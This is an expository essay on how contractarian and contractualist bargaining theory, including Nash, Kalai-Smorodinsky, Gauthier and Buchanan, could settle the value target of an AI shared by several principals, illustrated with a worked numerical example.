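# Contractarian and Contractualist Foundations for Bargained AI Value Targets

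## One AI, several principals, and two ideas of agreement

Contractarianism and contractualism are families of theories in moral and political philosophy that ground norms in agreement, but they differ over what gives an agreement its authority. Contractarians, who follow Thomas Hobbes, appeal to terms that self-interested people would accept because they benefit from them. Contractualists, who follow Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant, appeal to terms that one could justify to every person who has to live under them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human goals and values, have borrowed from both to help settle what an AI should aim at when the people or groups who share it want different things from it.

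An AI's value target is the set of goals, principles or standards that its developers build it to serve. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as possible targets, and argued that an AI aligned with one can differ a good deal from an AI aligned with another. A principal is a person or group on whose behalf the AI acts and who has a say in its value target. The word comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent whose aims or knowledge may differ from the principal's.

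LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual definition of alignment leaves open what or whose values are the proper targets. LaCroix also uses "principal" more broadly than usual, so that it can include people whom a system merely affects. In predictive policing, LaCroix notes, the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the model. Under the narrower definition, these communities are not principals, so a bargain among the principals could ignore them.

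### Why principals might settle it by agreement

It is fairly clear what it means for an AI to assist one person. But Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that the familiar instructions to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, give an AI too little guidance once multiple parties are involved.

One alternative is to add the parties' preferences together. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a rational decision-maker has to do this under certain conditions. The conditions are that each person and the AI satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, that everyone holds the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever every person does. If these hold, the AI must maximize a weighted sum of the individual utilities, U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ. The theorem does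 not fix the weights. Harsanyi defended equal weights separately, by imagining a chooser with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject this as a target for a shared AI, because setting the weights means comparing different people's utilities, which needs a moral defence that utility theory cannot supply. They also think the project is politically hopeless, because every developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI has incentives not to. Agreement requires less benevolence, since largely self-interested actors can accept common norms if each of them gains. They can also agree on a short list of norms without agreeing on a ranking of every possible outcome. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, add the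 moral reason that no party can simply impose its own view when all the parties must endorse the principles.

The parties may fail to reach an agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that this often does little harm, since each party can then use its own AI for its own ends and forgo only the gains from cooperation. Disagreement becomes dangerous when one party's AI seriously harms others. For cases in which real talks would be too slow or too expensive, they propose aligning AI with norms that the parties would agree to. This proposal faces an old objection from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Some contractarians concede the point and treat the contract as a thought experiment for finding out what rationality requires of people who could gain by cooperating. On that reading, the norms get their authority from the reasons for agreeing,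 so it matters even more what kind of reasons they are.

Engineers have begun to use bargaining in training methods. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, lists several techniques that combine the utilities of different groups through "welfare or bargaining objectives". It also covers work on the problem of parties misreporting their preferences to pull the final model their way, which may happen with any such method.

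### Three questions that separate the traditions

What moves the parties? Where do they start from? What counts as an objection? Contractarians and contractualists answer all three differently.

In the Hobbesian tradition, the parties agree because they expect to benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, by Ann Cudd and Seena Eftekhari, names the philosophers David Gauthier and Jan Narveson and the economist James Buchanan as the paradigm authors. Narveson held that we have a motive to accept morality because other people can prey on us and because we can all gain by cooperating. Gauthier assumed that the parties take no interest in one another's interests, because an argument that derives moral constraints from self-interest proves more if it doesn't assume any goodwill. But real people do care about others, and Donald Hubin objected that they may therefore refuse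 to keep a bargain designed for people who do not. Assuming goodwill also causes problems. Susan Dimock pointed out that a party who cares about the other side is open to exploitation, and thought this a particular danger for women, whom most cultures train to put others first.

In the Kantian view, people want to be able to justify themselves to others as an end in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, by Elizabeth Ashford and Tim Mulgan, says that contractarian parties also offer justifications, but only to get others to do what serves them. Two principals could therefore agree to the same terms for different reasons, and the difference would show if one of them could break the terms unnoticed.

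Contractarian parties start from what each would have if the talks failed. They know their own talents, holdings and strength, and whoever has less to lose can hold out for more. John Rawls, who revived social contract theory in the 1970s, warned that such a procedure may distribute goods "to each according to his threat advantage". Contractarians usually reply by ruling out force and fraud at the start, and Gauthier also rules out advantages gained by making others worse off. But moral norms are supposed to come out of the agreement, so the more of them a theorist assumes beforehand, the fewer are left for the agreement to establish. Cudd and Eftekhari report a continuing dispute over whether a contractarian may assume even that the parties are in symmetrical positions.

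Contractualists start from the explicit moral premise that persons have equal moral status, because each can assess reasons and act on them. For them, an agreement counts only if it respects that status. Rawls built this premise into the original position, an imagined situation in which rational, self-interested parties choose principles of justice. Behind a "veil of ignorance", they do not know which person they will be, or anything about their own class, social status, intelligence, health or wealth, so nobody can design principles to suit themselves.

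Rawls belongs to the Kantian line only in part, since his parties pursue their own interests and their ignorance makes them impartial. (Ken Binmore, a game theorist, later gave the original position an evolutionary reading.) T. M. Scanlon, the other leading contractualist, uses no veil of ignorance. His parties know who they are and look for principles that no one could reasonably reject.

A contractarian party can object that a deal leaves it no better off than having no deal, or that it could get more by holding out. Both objections depend on its power to refuse. A contractualist objects by pointing to the burden that a principle puts on her, and the others weigh it against the burdens that the alternatives would put on them. Her objection counts even if she has no leverage. Suppose a shared AI harms someone who can neither contribute to it nor disrupt it. Self-interested bargainers have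 no reason to seek her consent, but contractualism gives her as much standing as the AI's owners. Critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum have argued that contractarianism leaves out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals for the same reason.

### "Contractualist" often means both

Authors writing about AI seldom distinguish "contractarian" from "contractualist". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "contractualist" broadly, to include contractarianism along with the views of Rawls and Scanlon. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of work in moral psychology, uses the terms "Hobbesian" and "Kantian" contractualism. Philosophers do this too. Bocchiola (2015), reviewing a book by Nicholas Southwood, sorts the field into Hobbesian and Kantian contractualisms. Ashford and Mulgan, though, reserve "contractualism" for Scanlon's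 theory. Because usage varies, readers have to look at how an author defines the agreement rather than rely on the label.

Levine and colleagues cite Gauthier and Scanlon side by side as sources of "contractualism", but their contract is an agreement that self-interested agents enter freely because each expects to do better than with its best outside option. That is a contractarian answer to all three questions. In a footnote, they allow that the aim could instead be a solution that nobody can reasonably reject, and suggest that much of their account would survive the change. Much of the engineering might survive, but the AI would have to weigh people's complaints against one another, which is a different task from estimating what each person gains.

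In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar (2026) directly charge a companion article on human moral judgement with conflation. They argue that explaining how people judge dealings between unequal parties requires standards of fairness and justification as well as strategic self-interest.

Le Pargneux defends the common label by arguing that all these theories share two features, rational parties and mutual benefit. The evidence that Scanlon's theory includes mutual benefit is thin. Le Pargneux quotes Scanlon as saying that gains and losses in well-being are in many cases the most relevant factors in deciding whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, but that does not imply that everyone must gain.

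### The bargaining problem

Contractarians draw on mathematics that goes back to Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two people who have "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". Nash took the simpler case, in which neither can affect the other without the other's consent. This excludes threats, a restriction that is easy to forget when applying his result to parties who can hurt each other.

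*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth 1977) defines a bargaining problem as a set of points in the plane, called the feasible set, and one special point, called the disagreement point. Each point in the feasible set gives the two parties' utilities from a possible agreement. The disagreement point gives their utilities if they reach no agreement. Utility here means a number that represents a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. Since the parties can agree to a gamble between two outcomes, any point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. The frontier is the set of feasible outcomes at which neither party can gain unless the other loses.

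Which point on the frontier should they choose? The Nash solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Nash showed that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the outcome lies on the frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero of one person's utility does not change which agreement the rule picks.
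- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options that the parties would not have chosen drop out, the choice stays where it was.

Roth proved that efficiency can be replaced by individual rationality, the condition that each party gains from the deal, without changing the result. This fits the contractarian picture rather well, because a self-interested party insists only on its own gain.

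Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model also gives a reason to think that self-interested bargainers would end up near this point. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, which shrinks with each refusal. If the surplus keeps 90 percent of its value from one round to the next, the first proposer gets about 53 percent and the other about 47. As the parties become more patient, the split approaches the Nash solution. But not every contractarian accepts Nash's rule. Gauthier preferred the bargain that minimizes the largest relative concession.

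### Ada and Ben

Ada and Ben jointly own an AI and must agree on its value target. The frontier consists of straight lines joining (0,100), (60,80) and (100,0), where the first number is Ada's utility and the second is Ben's. The AI serves only Ben's aims at (0,100), serves only Ada's at (100,0), and follows a compromise at (60,80). If they reach no agreement, each gets 0, so the disagreement point is (0,0). Their gains from agreement therefore equal their utilities, and the Nash solution is the point on the frontier where the product of their utilities is largest. We separately assume that each would also have 0 if the other did not exist, so that neither starts negotiating with an advantage taken from the other.

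| Outcome (Ada, Ben) | Product of gains |
|---|---|
| (0, 100) | 0 |
| (30, 90) | 2,700 |
| (60, 80) | 4,800 |
| (80, 40) | 3,200 |
| (100, 0) | 0 |

No point between these does better. Let a be Ada's utility. From (0,100) to (60,80), Ben loses one point for every three that Ada gains, so the product of their utilities is a(100 − a/3). This would peak at a = 150, so it rises along the whole segment. From (60,80) to (100,0), Ben loses two points for each one that Ada gains, so the product is a(200 − 2a). This would peak at a = 50, so it falls along the whole segment. The maximum product is therefore 4,800, at (60,80).

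Nash's conditions give the same answer without any multiplying. Dividing Ada's numbers by 60 and Ben's by 80 moves the corner to (1,1) and the two ends to (0, 1.25) and (1.67, 0). No feasible point then has coordinates that add up to more than 2. Consider a larger problem that contains every pair of non-negative numbers adding up to 2 or less. Swapping the two people leaves it unchanged, so efficiency and symmetry select (1,1). Ada and Ben's rescaled problem is this larger one with some unchosen options removed, so by independence (1,1) remains the choice. By scale invariance, the choice in their original numbers is (60,80).

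Ada's and Ben's scales are not assumed to be comparable, so (60,80) does not mean that Ben does better than Ada. Ada's 60 shows where the compromise stands among her own preferences, and Ben's 80 does the same for his. Dividing all of Ben's numbers by ten would describe the same preferences. The corner would become (60,8) and the product 480, which would still be the largest available.

The sum of the utilities, by contrast, depends on the scales used. On the original scales, the sum is highest at the compromise, at 140, compared with 100 if either person gets everything. If Ben's numbers are divided by ten, the sum is 68 at the compromise and 100 if Ada gets everything. An AI that maximized the unweighted sum would then serve Ada alone because of a change in notation. Harsanyi's weights are meant to prevent this, but someone has to choose them.

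Nash's rule avoids that choice, but it can leave a risk-averse agent with a smaller share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through the division of a pie between a risk-neutral agent and a risk-averse one whose utility is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives two thirds of the pie to the risk-neutral agent. The risk-averse agent settles for less because it gets most of its satisfaction from the first few slices, and the calculation ignores how much it needs the pie.

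Contractualists must also decide whether Ada could reasonably reject the compromise. To do so, they have to compare her burden under it with Ben's burden under the alternatives, and they cannot make that comparison using numbers from two different scales. They would have to ask what the AI does for Ada and Ben, including whether the forty points Ada misses represent a postponed holiday or an untreated illness.

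## Gauthier: the bargain with the smallest largest concession

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier developed the most complete modern version of contractarianism in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that rational people who care only about satisfying their own preferences would still accept moral limits on how they do so, even though morality sometimes requires passing up an advantage, which seems to conflict with rational choice theory. In many situations, everyone ends up worse off because each person directly pursues their own advantage. If another outcome would benefit them all, they have a reason to agree on a principle that leads to it. Gauthier identifies morality with the principle they would agree on.

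Moore's *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality* explains the appeal of this strategy. Self-interest is an unproblematic motive, so if moral rules further our interests, it is easy to say why we should follow them. Anita Superson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, replies that this would satisfy only the sceptic who asks "why should I be moral?", not someone who thinks it enough to act morally without caring about morality, or someone who denies that there are any moral truths.

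Gauthier uses no veil of ignorance, and his bargainers don't always need morality. *Morals by Agreement* describes a perfectly competitive market as a "morally free zone", because self-interested trading there leads to the frontier. *Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier and his critics, lists the conditions for such a market: private ownership, private consumption, no side effects on third parties, and certainty about prices and production. Morality is needed only where one of these conditions fails. Ada and Ben's jointly owned AI fails the condition of private consumption, because Ada cannot choose its value target for herself without also choosing it for Ben.

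Gauthier describes an impartial chooser who knows what abilities and preferences people might have but not which of them are her own. Her position, the "Archimedean point," resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, but Gauthier uses it as a check. The bargain is supposed to set the terms, and the chooser then confirms that she would have picked the same ones.

### Measuring a concession

In Gauthier's bargain, each party first claims the most it could get while leaving the other no worse off than without a deal. These claims are usually incompatible, so the parties then make concessions. For example, Ada and Ben each claim 100, but the AI cannot deliver both.

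A party's relative concession is

(best attainable − received) / (best attainable − disagreement payoff).

The ratio is 0 if the party gets everything it claimed, and 1 if it gains nothing from the agreement. Changing the units or the zero of Ada's utility scale changes the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Gauthier can therefore compare Ada's concession with Ben's without comparing their utilities.

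The rule, minimax relative concession, is to choose the outcome at which the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

| Outcome (Ada, Ben) | Ada's concession | Ben's concession | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 90) | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| (60, 80), the Nash solution | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| (66.7, 66.7), Gauthier's rule | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| (80, 40) | 20% | 60% | 60% |

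At the Nash solution, Ada gives up twice as large a share of her possible gain as Ben does. Moving from (60,80) towards (100,0) reduces her concession and increases his. On that part of the frontier, Ben gets 200 − 2a when Ada gets a. Since both claimed 100, their concessions are equal when a = 200 − 2a, so a = 66.7 and each gives up one third. Moving along the frontier in either direction from there would raise one person's concession above a third.

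The AI can reach this point by lottery, with a five-sixths chance of following the compromise and a one-sixth chance of serving only Ada's aims. Ada's expected utility is then 5/6 × 60 + 1/6 × 100, and Ben's is 5/6 × 80. Both are about 66.7.

### Who should concede next

To explain why self-interested people would care about the largest concession, Gauthier adapted an argument from the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen. In 1930, Zeuthen asked which of two negotiators should give way when their proposals conflict. He compared what each would lose by accepting the other's proposal with what each would lose if the talks collapsed. Whoever has the smaller ratio of the first loss to the second is less willing to risk a breakdown, and concedes next.

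Suppose Ada proposes (66.7, 66.7) and Ben proposes (60, 80). Ada would lose 6.7 of her 66.7, or 10 percent, by accepting Ben's proposal. Ben would lose 13.3 of his 80, or about 17 percent, by accepting Ada's. Ada would lose the smaller share, so she has to concede. Under Zeuthen's test, the party whose proposal has the smaller product of gains always concedes, so the parties end up at the Nash solution. *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* recounts that John Harsanyi derived Nash's result from Zeuthen's model in this way in 1956.

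Gauthier measures each concession from the party's original claim instead of its latest proposal, and this reverses the result. Ben's proposal requires Ada to give up 40 percent of what she could have gained, while Ada's requires each of them to give up a third of their potential gain. Ben must give way because his proposal requires a larger concession than hers requires of anyone. Gauthier argues that because the parties are equally rational, no one can expect another to make a larger concession than he would be willing to make himself.

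Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, objects that "concession" changes meaning during the argument, from a fraction to something a person does in a negotiation. A rational person may plausibly expect others to act only as he would in the same circumstances, but giving up the same fraction does not put Ada and Ben in the same circumstances. They may have different moves available, and Gauthier says little about what those moves are. Binmore also doubts that the opening claims matter, because both parties can work them out in advance and learn nothing new when they are announced.

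One could reply that the rule isn't meant to predict how people haggle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gauthier's bargainer wants to get as much as she can while also securing the others' agreement and later compliance, and she judges whether her own concession is reasonable next to theirs. Ada might well resent conceding twice as much as Ben and so keep the deal less faithfully. But this argument applies better to real people than to Gauthier's bargainers. A bargainer with no interest in Ben would care about his concession only if it affected her own share.

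Nalebuff (2019) offers a different kind of support. Nash's conditions give different answers depending on whether the parties count their gains from no agreement or their sacrifices from an ideal, and it would be odd if a fair bargain depended on how it was described. Nalebuff restricts the independence condition and looks for rules that give the same answer both ways. Once each party's scale runs from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at its largest possible gain, any such rule must choose a point between the one with the largest total gain and the best one with equal gains. For Ada and Ben, this leaves only the stretch between Nash's outcome, (60,80), and Gauthier's, (66.7,66.7), with both included.

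### The match with Kalai and Smorodinsky, and more than two parties

For two parties, minimax relative concession picks the same outcome as a rule that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. They draw a line from the disagreement point to the ideal point, where each party would get its best attainable payoff, and choose the point where it crosses the frontier. For Ada and Ben, the line runs from (0,0) to (100,100) and crosses at (66.7,66.7). Every point on the line gives both parties the same share of their possible gain, so they also concede the same share. Moving along the frontier from the crossing would reduce one party's concession only by increasing the other's, so the larger concession is smallest at the crossing.

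Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's conditions of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity condition. Suppose the options improve so that, whatever Ben demands, Ada can get at least as much as before, while the best that each could hope for stays the same. The condition requires that Ada not end up with less.

The Nash solution can violate this. If an upgrade to the AI lets Ada have 50 at no cost to Ben, the frontier runs from (0,100) to (50,100) and then in a straight line to (100,0). The product of gains is then largest at (50,100), where it is 5,000. The upgrade makes the AI better at serving Ada, but it lowers her gain from 60 to 50. Under Gauthier's rule she stays at 66.7.

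But the same rule lets unused options affect the outcome. Suppose that, on the original frontier, a technical limit prevents the AI from ever giving Ben more than 80. The Nash solution stays at (60,80) because that point is still available. But Ben's claim falls to 80, and equal concessions now lead to about (71.4, 57.1). Ben loses more than nine points because the limit removed outcomes he would not have received anyway. People who measure a concession against what a person could have had will accept this result. Binmore doesn't, and sees no general basis for saying that Ada's bargaining position improves whenever her options do.

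With more than two parties, equal concessions may be wasteful. Suppose Ada and Ben must divide 100 points, while a third principal, Cleo, can get up to 100 points from the AI without reducing what they get. If Ada and Ben split evenly, each concedes half, and any other split makes one of them concede more, so the smallest possible largest concession is one half. Making Cleo concede half as well would take 50 points from her without helping Ada or Ben. Gauthier's rule does not require this, because it limits only the largest concession. The outcome must also lie on the frontier, so Cleo gets all 100. In more complicated cases, the parties may also have to minimize the second-largest concession, then the third-largest, and so on.

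The two rules also differ in how they treat the number of parties. If Ben's side consists of nine people with identical preferences, each counted as a separate party, Nash's product includes their gain nine times and is largest at (30,90). Gauthier's rule still gives (66.7,66.7), because nine identical concessions are no larger than one. A group can therefore improve its terms by registering its members as separate principals under Nash's rule, but not under Gauthier's. However, Gauthier's rule also gives the interests of nine people no more weight against Ada's than the interests of one.

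### The Lockean proviso

All these results depend on the disagreement payoffs, which a party may be able to change before the talks begin. Suppose Ben has been taking computing power that belongs to Ada. Without an agreement he would have 40, and she would have −20, which is 20 points worse than if he did not exist. The most that she can now claim is 80, because Ben will not accept less than 40, while he can still claim 100. Gauthier's rule then leads to about (51.4, 82.9), where each concedes two sevenths of the possible gain. Ben's taking has earned him 16 points. (The Nash solution happens to stay at (60,80), because the frontier bends so sharply there.)

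Gauthier blocks this with the Lockean proviso, which he took from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke. Locke's condition was that people who take land for themselves must leave "enough, and as good" for others. In Gauthier's version, no one may improve their own position by worsening someone else's, unless they would otherwise be made worse off by dealing with that person. Worsening is measured against what the other person would have had on her own, so Ada and Ben's starting point goes back to (0,0). Buchanan instead lets the parties bargain from wherever conflict has left them.

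The proviso doesn't make the parties equal. If Ada has rare skills or large savings that she got without making anyone worse off, she can use them to bargain for more.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier bases his argument for the proviso on compliance and illustrates it with a story about masters and slaves. The masters notice that coercion is expensive, so they offer to free the slaves if they will keep serving voluntarily on somewhat better terms. Both groups would gain, so the slaves agree. But once they are free, they have no reason to keep terms that reflect only the force their masters used to have. The masters should have foreseen this. If they want a lasting agreement, they have to offer one that does not reward them for their earlier coercion.

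The argument works only if the masters cannot easily bring coercion back. If they can, the former slaves have a strong reason to keep serving. Ada would be in a similar position if Ben could resume taking her computing power whenever she stopped cooperating. She would compare the 51.4 she gets under the agreement with −20, and 66.7 would not be available.

Gauthier's second answer is that a rational person would be disposed to keep fair agreements but not unfair ones, and would be known for it. Ben could then expect to gain nothing from a deal that started with theft. Gauthier calls this disposition narrow compliance. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem in its definition, and Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, offered what he called a friendly amendment to fix it. The question of whether such a disposition is rational at all falls under Gauthier's idea of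 the constrained maximizer, an agent who keeps fair bargains with others disposed to keep them.

Critics have long suspected that the proviso brings morality into an argument that was supposed to start without it. *Morals by Convention* defends Gauthier by arguing that self-interested parties would accept the proviso because they cannot get a stable agreement otherwise, and that the masters would also save the cost of keeping slaves. But the thesis also calls the proviso essentially a moral constraint, and it is hard to see how self-interest alone could justify its full content. An agreement is stable as long as the weaker party has no better option than keeping it. If Ben's power to harm Ada is secure, terms that reflect that power can be stable too.

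Binmore's objection comes from game theory. Gauthier dismissed bargaining from threats, arguing that the threats are idle because the parties would never carry them out. Binmore answers that what rational people agree to depends on what would happen if they failed to agree, even though this never happens. A credible threat therefore affects the bargain without anyone acting on it. Binmore has doubts about models in which people can bind themselves to threats, but he also thinks that a theorist is not free to choose the starting point, which should follow from the parties' situation.

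### The 2013 revision

By 1993 Gauthier had given up his original rule and endorsed the Nash solution. Twenty years later he went back to a rule very like the original, but with a different account of what rationality requires.

*Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (Gauthier, 2013) begins with two simple, similar interactions. When people each maximize their own utility, they reach an outcome on the frontier, called a Pareto-optimal outcome, in one interaction but not in the other. Gauthier concludes that a rational outcome is a Pareto-optimal one, and that rational people should cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome of this kind instead of each seeking the best reply to what the others do.

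In another article from the same year, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes, Gauthier stops treating the derivation of morality as a bargaining problem. The parties are now "rational cooperators", who do not want to leave the benefits of cooperation on the table. They are no less self-interested than before. Each has a cooperative minimum, which is what it gets if it receives none of the benefits of cooperation, and a cooperative maximum, which is what it gets if it receives all of them. A party's proportionate gain is

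(received − cooperative minimum) / (cooperative maximum − cooperative minimum).

Under the principle of maximin proportionate gain, the parties make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. If Ada and Ben each have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100, the answer is again (66.7,66.7), which gives each two thirds of the possible gain. The answers match because, with the same end points, a party's proportionate gain is one minus its relative concession, so maximizing the smallest gain also minimizes the largest concession.

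The revision avoids some of Binmore's criticism, because Gauthier no longer has to say how a sequence of offers would lead to the result. But cooperating to reach the frontier doesn't determine which point on it Ada and Ben should choose. Even (0,100), where Ada gets nothing, is Pareto-optimal. The choice therefore depends entirely on maximin proportionate gain, which needs its own defence.

It is also unclear whether someone not already inclined to cooperate has any reason to accept the new account of rationality. *Reason and Pareto‐Optimization* (Browne, 2017) examines this account as a defence of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. An orthodox maximizer would agree that mutual cooperation is better for both and still ask why that is a reason for her not to cheat. Gauthier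 originally meant to answer her using her own conception of rationality, but the 2013 version requires her to adopt a different one.

### Does rationality pick out one bargain?

Contractarians who use bargaining theory usually want a single answer, since an agreement cannot settle what justice requires if rational people could just as well have agreed on something else. They usually reach one partly by assuming symmetry, the condition that parties in identical positions gain equally. Gauthier appeals to equal rationality for a similar purpose.

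In the late 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that symmetry does not follow from the idea of rational expectations, because a party who expects an unequal division need not be making a mistake. In 2014, John Thrasher brought a related charge against both Gauthier and contractarians who use the Nash solution. He argued that symmetry is a substantive constraint on the outcome, not an implication of rationality, so contractarians are not entitled to assume it.

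Nash devised a simple game, later analysed by Binmore, that shows why the charge has force. Ada and Ben name their demands simultaneously. If the AI can satisfy both demands, they get what they asked for, and otherwise they get nothing. If Ada expects Ben to demand 80, her best reply is to demand 60. If she expects him to demand 40, her best reply is to demand 80. In either case Ben's demand is also the best reply to hers, and the same holds at every point on the frontier where both gain something. Both can be perfectly rational at any of these points, so rationality alone doesn't determine the division.

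Binmore gets a definite answer by making the parties slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Each must then weigh a slightly larger demand against a slightly higher risk of getting nothing. At Gauthier's outcome, Ben has more reason than Ada to raise his demand. A one percent increase in his demand uses up half as much room as a one percent increase in hers, because each point for Ada costs Ben two at that part of the frontier. The demands therefore shift in Ben's favor until they are close to (60,80), the Nash solution. If this is the right way to make the game determinate, it counts against Gauthier's rule. Binmore also thinks that no rule is right for every kind of negotiation. Hervé Moulin designed a game that produces the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome, but the players have to bid probabilities against each other for the right to propose, and a referee has to run the lotteries. Binmore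 asks who organized such a game and why the players would obey its rules.

In 2015 Johanna Thoma defended symmetry against critics like Thrasher. Thoma argues that these critics misunderstand the question contractarians are asking, and that one can derive symmetry without moral assumptions once the question is understood correctly. The derivation concerns what the parties must believe, when they agree, about which agreements are feasible. It does not explain how they come to share those beliefs, and Thoma acknowledges that it does not show that they could converge on only one division.

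So even if Thoma is right, Gauthier needs more than symmetry. The Nash solution and minimax relative concession both satisfy symmetry, but they give different results for Ada and Ben, whose positions are not symmetrical. The two rules differ on whether outcomes that nobody would choose should affect the bargain, and a derivation of symmetry doesn't settle that.

### Preferences about other people

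Gauthier excludes preferences about the other party from the bargain. He calls the remaining preferences "non-tuistic", from the Latin for "you". The example of Ada and Ben shows what happens if the bargain includes the excluded preferences.

Suppose Ben is fond of Ada, and his overall utility is what he gets for himself plus half of what she gets. The compromise is now worth 110 to him, and it becomes his best outcome. If the parties use these numbers, equal concessions lead to a point where Ada gets about 76.9 and Ben gets about 46.2 for himself, compared with 66.7 without the fondness. He minds the change less than a stranger would, since he values her gain, but the rule still gives him less because of his goodwill. This is the exploitation that Susan Dimock warned about. Gauthier wrote in 1984 that fellow-feeling becomes a source of exploitation if it leads people to accept arrangements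 that would otherwise disadvantage them.

Suppose that Ben envies her, and that his overall utility is what he gets minus half of what she gets. The most she can claim falls to 80, because he would prefer no agreement to one that gave her more. Equal concessions then give her 48 and him 84, which is more than 17 points above what he would get without envy. He would therefore have an incentive to feel envy, or at least to pretend to.

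Gauthier and Rawls both dismiss envy and spite as irrational, on the ground that they make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible. In the example, however, Ada and Ben both still gain despite these emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia, following Superson, adds that such emotions are common, so a theory that leaves them out applies to far fewer people. Judging by the numbers, a better reason to leave them out is that parties should not get a larger share by resenting each other. But that reason appeals to fairness, which Gauthier was trying not to rely on at this stage.

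Excluding concern for others would also rule out Andrew Cohen's proposal that contractarians could protect animals through the people who care about them. Suppose Bob cares about his dog, Rosko, and will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties to Rosko. The dog then has moral standing in the agreement, although it took no part in making it. Julia Tanner replied that this standing depends on what the contractors happen to care about, so they may protect some animals and ignore others, or drop the protection when it becomes inconvenient.

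## Buchanan: a constitution agreed from unequal positions

In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan (1975) starts "from where we are", which may include the results of theft, and asks what constitution people could still agree on. He has no rule like the Lockean proviso, which cancels whatever Ben gained by taking Ada's computing power before they start to bargain.

In his fourth chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan aims for an argument that holds however equal or unequal people's talents turn out to be. Many social contract theories assume that the parties begin as equals. He avoids this assumption because a critic could attack the whole theory by pointing out that people are not equal. He also thinks the case for a free society is stronger if unequal, self-interested people would also agree on a system of rights.

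Buchanan's parties also begin without property, since the theory is meant to explain where property comes from. Each has only preferences, abilities and surroundings, and people may differ in all three. Someone of modest talent on fertile land may do better than a gifted person on bare rock.

### The natural equilibrium

Buchanan imagines two people living alone on separate islands, and then puts them on the same one, where they have to share its resources. Each can also steal what the other has stored, and the one who produces more isn't necessarily better at stealing. To prevent theft, both have to spend effort hiding and guarding their stores.

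Suppose that at first they leave each other alone. A puts in six units of effort and gets ten units of bananas, while B puts in five and gets twelve. This truce doesn't last, because each does better by stealing bananas they expect the other to leave unguarded. Each keeps adjusting to the other's raids and defences until they reach the natural equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only their own tactics. The economist Winston Bush called the resulting holdings the "natural distribution".

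The natural equilibrium is wasteful, but both people can predict fairly well what they will have, which gives them a baseline for judging any agreement. They cannot reach the equilibrium by agreement, because until they are in it, neither knows what they would have if they refused a deal.

Scruples weaken a person's bargaining position in Buchanan's account. If A has moral inhibitions about stealing and B has none, B may do better in the natural equilibrium than by living on his own work. B can then hold out for more in any later bargain.

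### From disarmament to slavery

In the natural equilibrium, both people use effort on raiding and guarding that they could put into production. Their first agreement is therefore a disarmament contract, in which each agrees to cut back if the other does too. At this stage they have accepted limits on their behaviour, but neither has recognized the other's ownership of anything.

The obvious next step would be for each person to keep what he or she produces. John Locke thought people had a natural right to this. Buchanan gives this rule no special standing, but he thinks two people may well settle on it if both prefer it to anarchy, because it is simple and easy to recognize.

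But one of them may prefer anarchy. Suppose A produces a lot, while B has poor land and gets more by stealing from A than by farming. B would lose from a rule that everyone keeps their own produce. A therefore has to transfer some goods to B first, enough to make B better off under the rule than as a thief. A can still gain if it loses less through the transfer than it did through the thefts. The poorer party can therefore have the stronger threat. Pierre Lemieux, in a 2018 essay for Econlib, calls people like B "Rambos" who may need buying off, and says the argument disturbed him as a libertarian because it could justify a welfare state.

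If the difference in strength is large enough, the strong can kill the weak or seize nearly everything they produce. Buchanan thinks the two sides might then agree to something like a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence. Both gain compared with the natural equilibrium, since the masters spend less on force and the slaves keep more. Buchanan admits this is a "somewhat tortuous" way to interpret slavery, but he wants his theory to cover every institution. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, points out that Grotius, Hobbes and Locke had already discussed prisoners of war who accept enslavement to avoid execution. Buchanan later added that slavery counts as an exchange only if slaves keep some control over what they do, such as how hard they work, because a slave without any would be like a clock, and the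 master would have nobody to bargain with.

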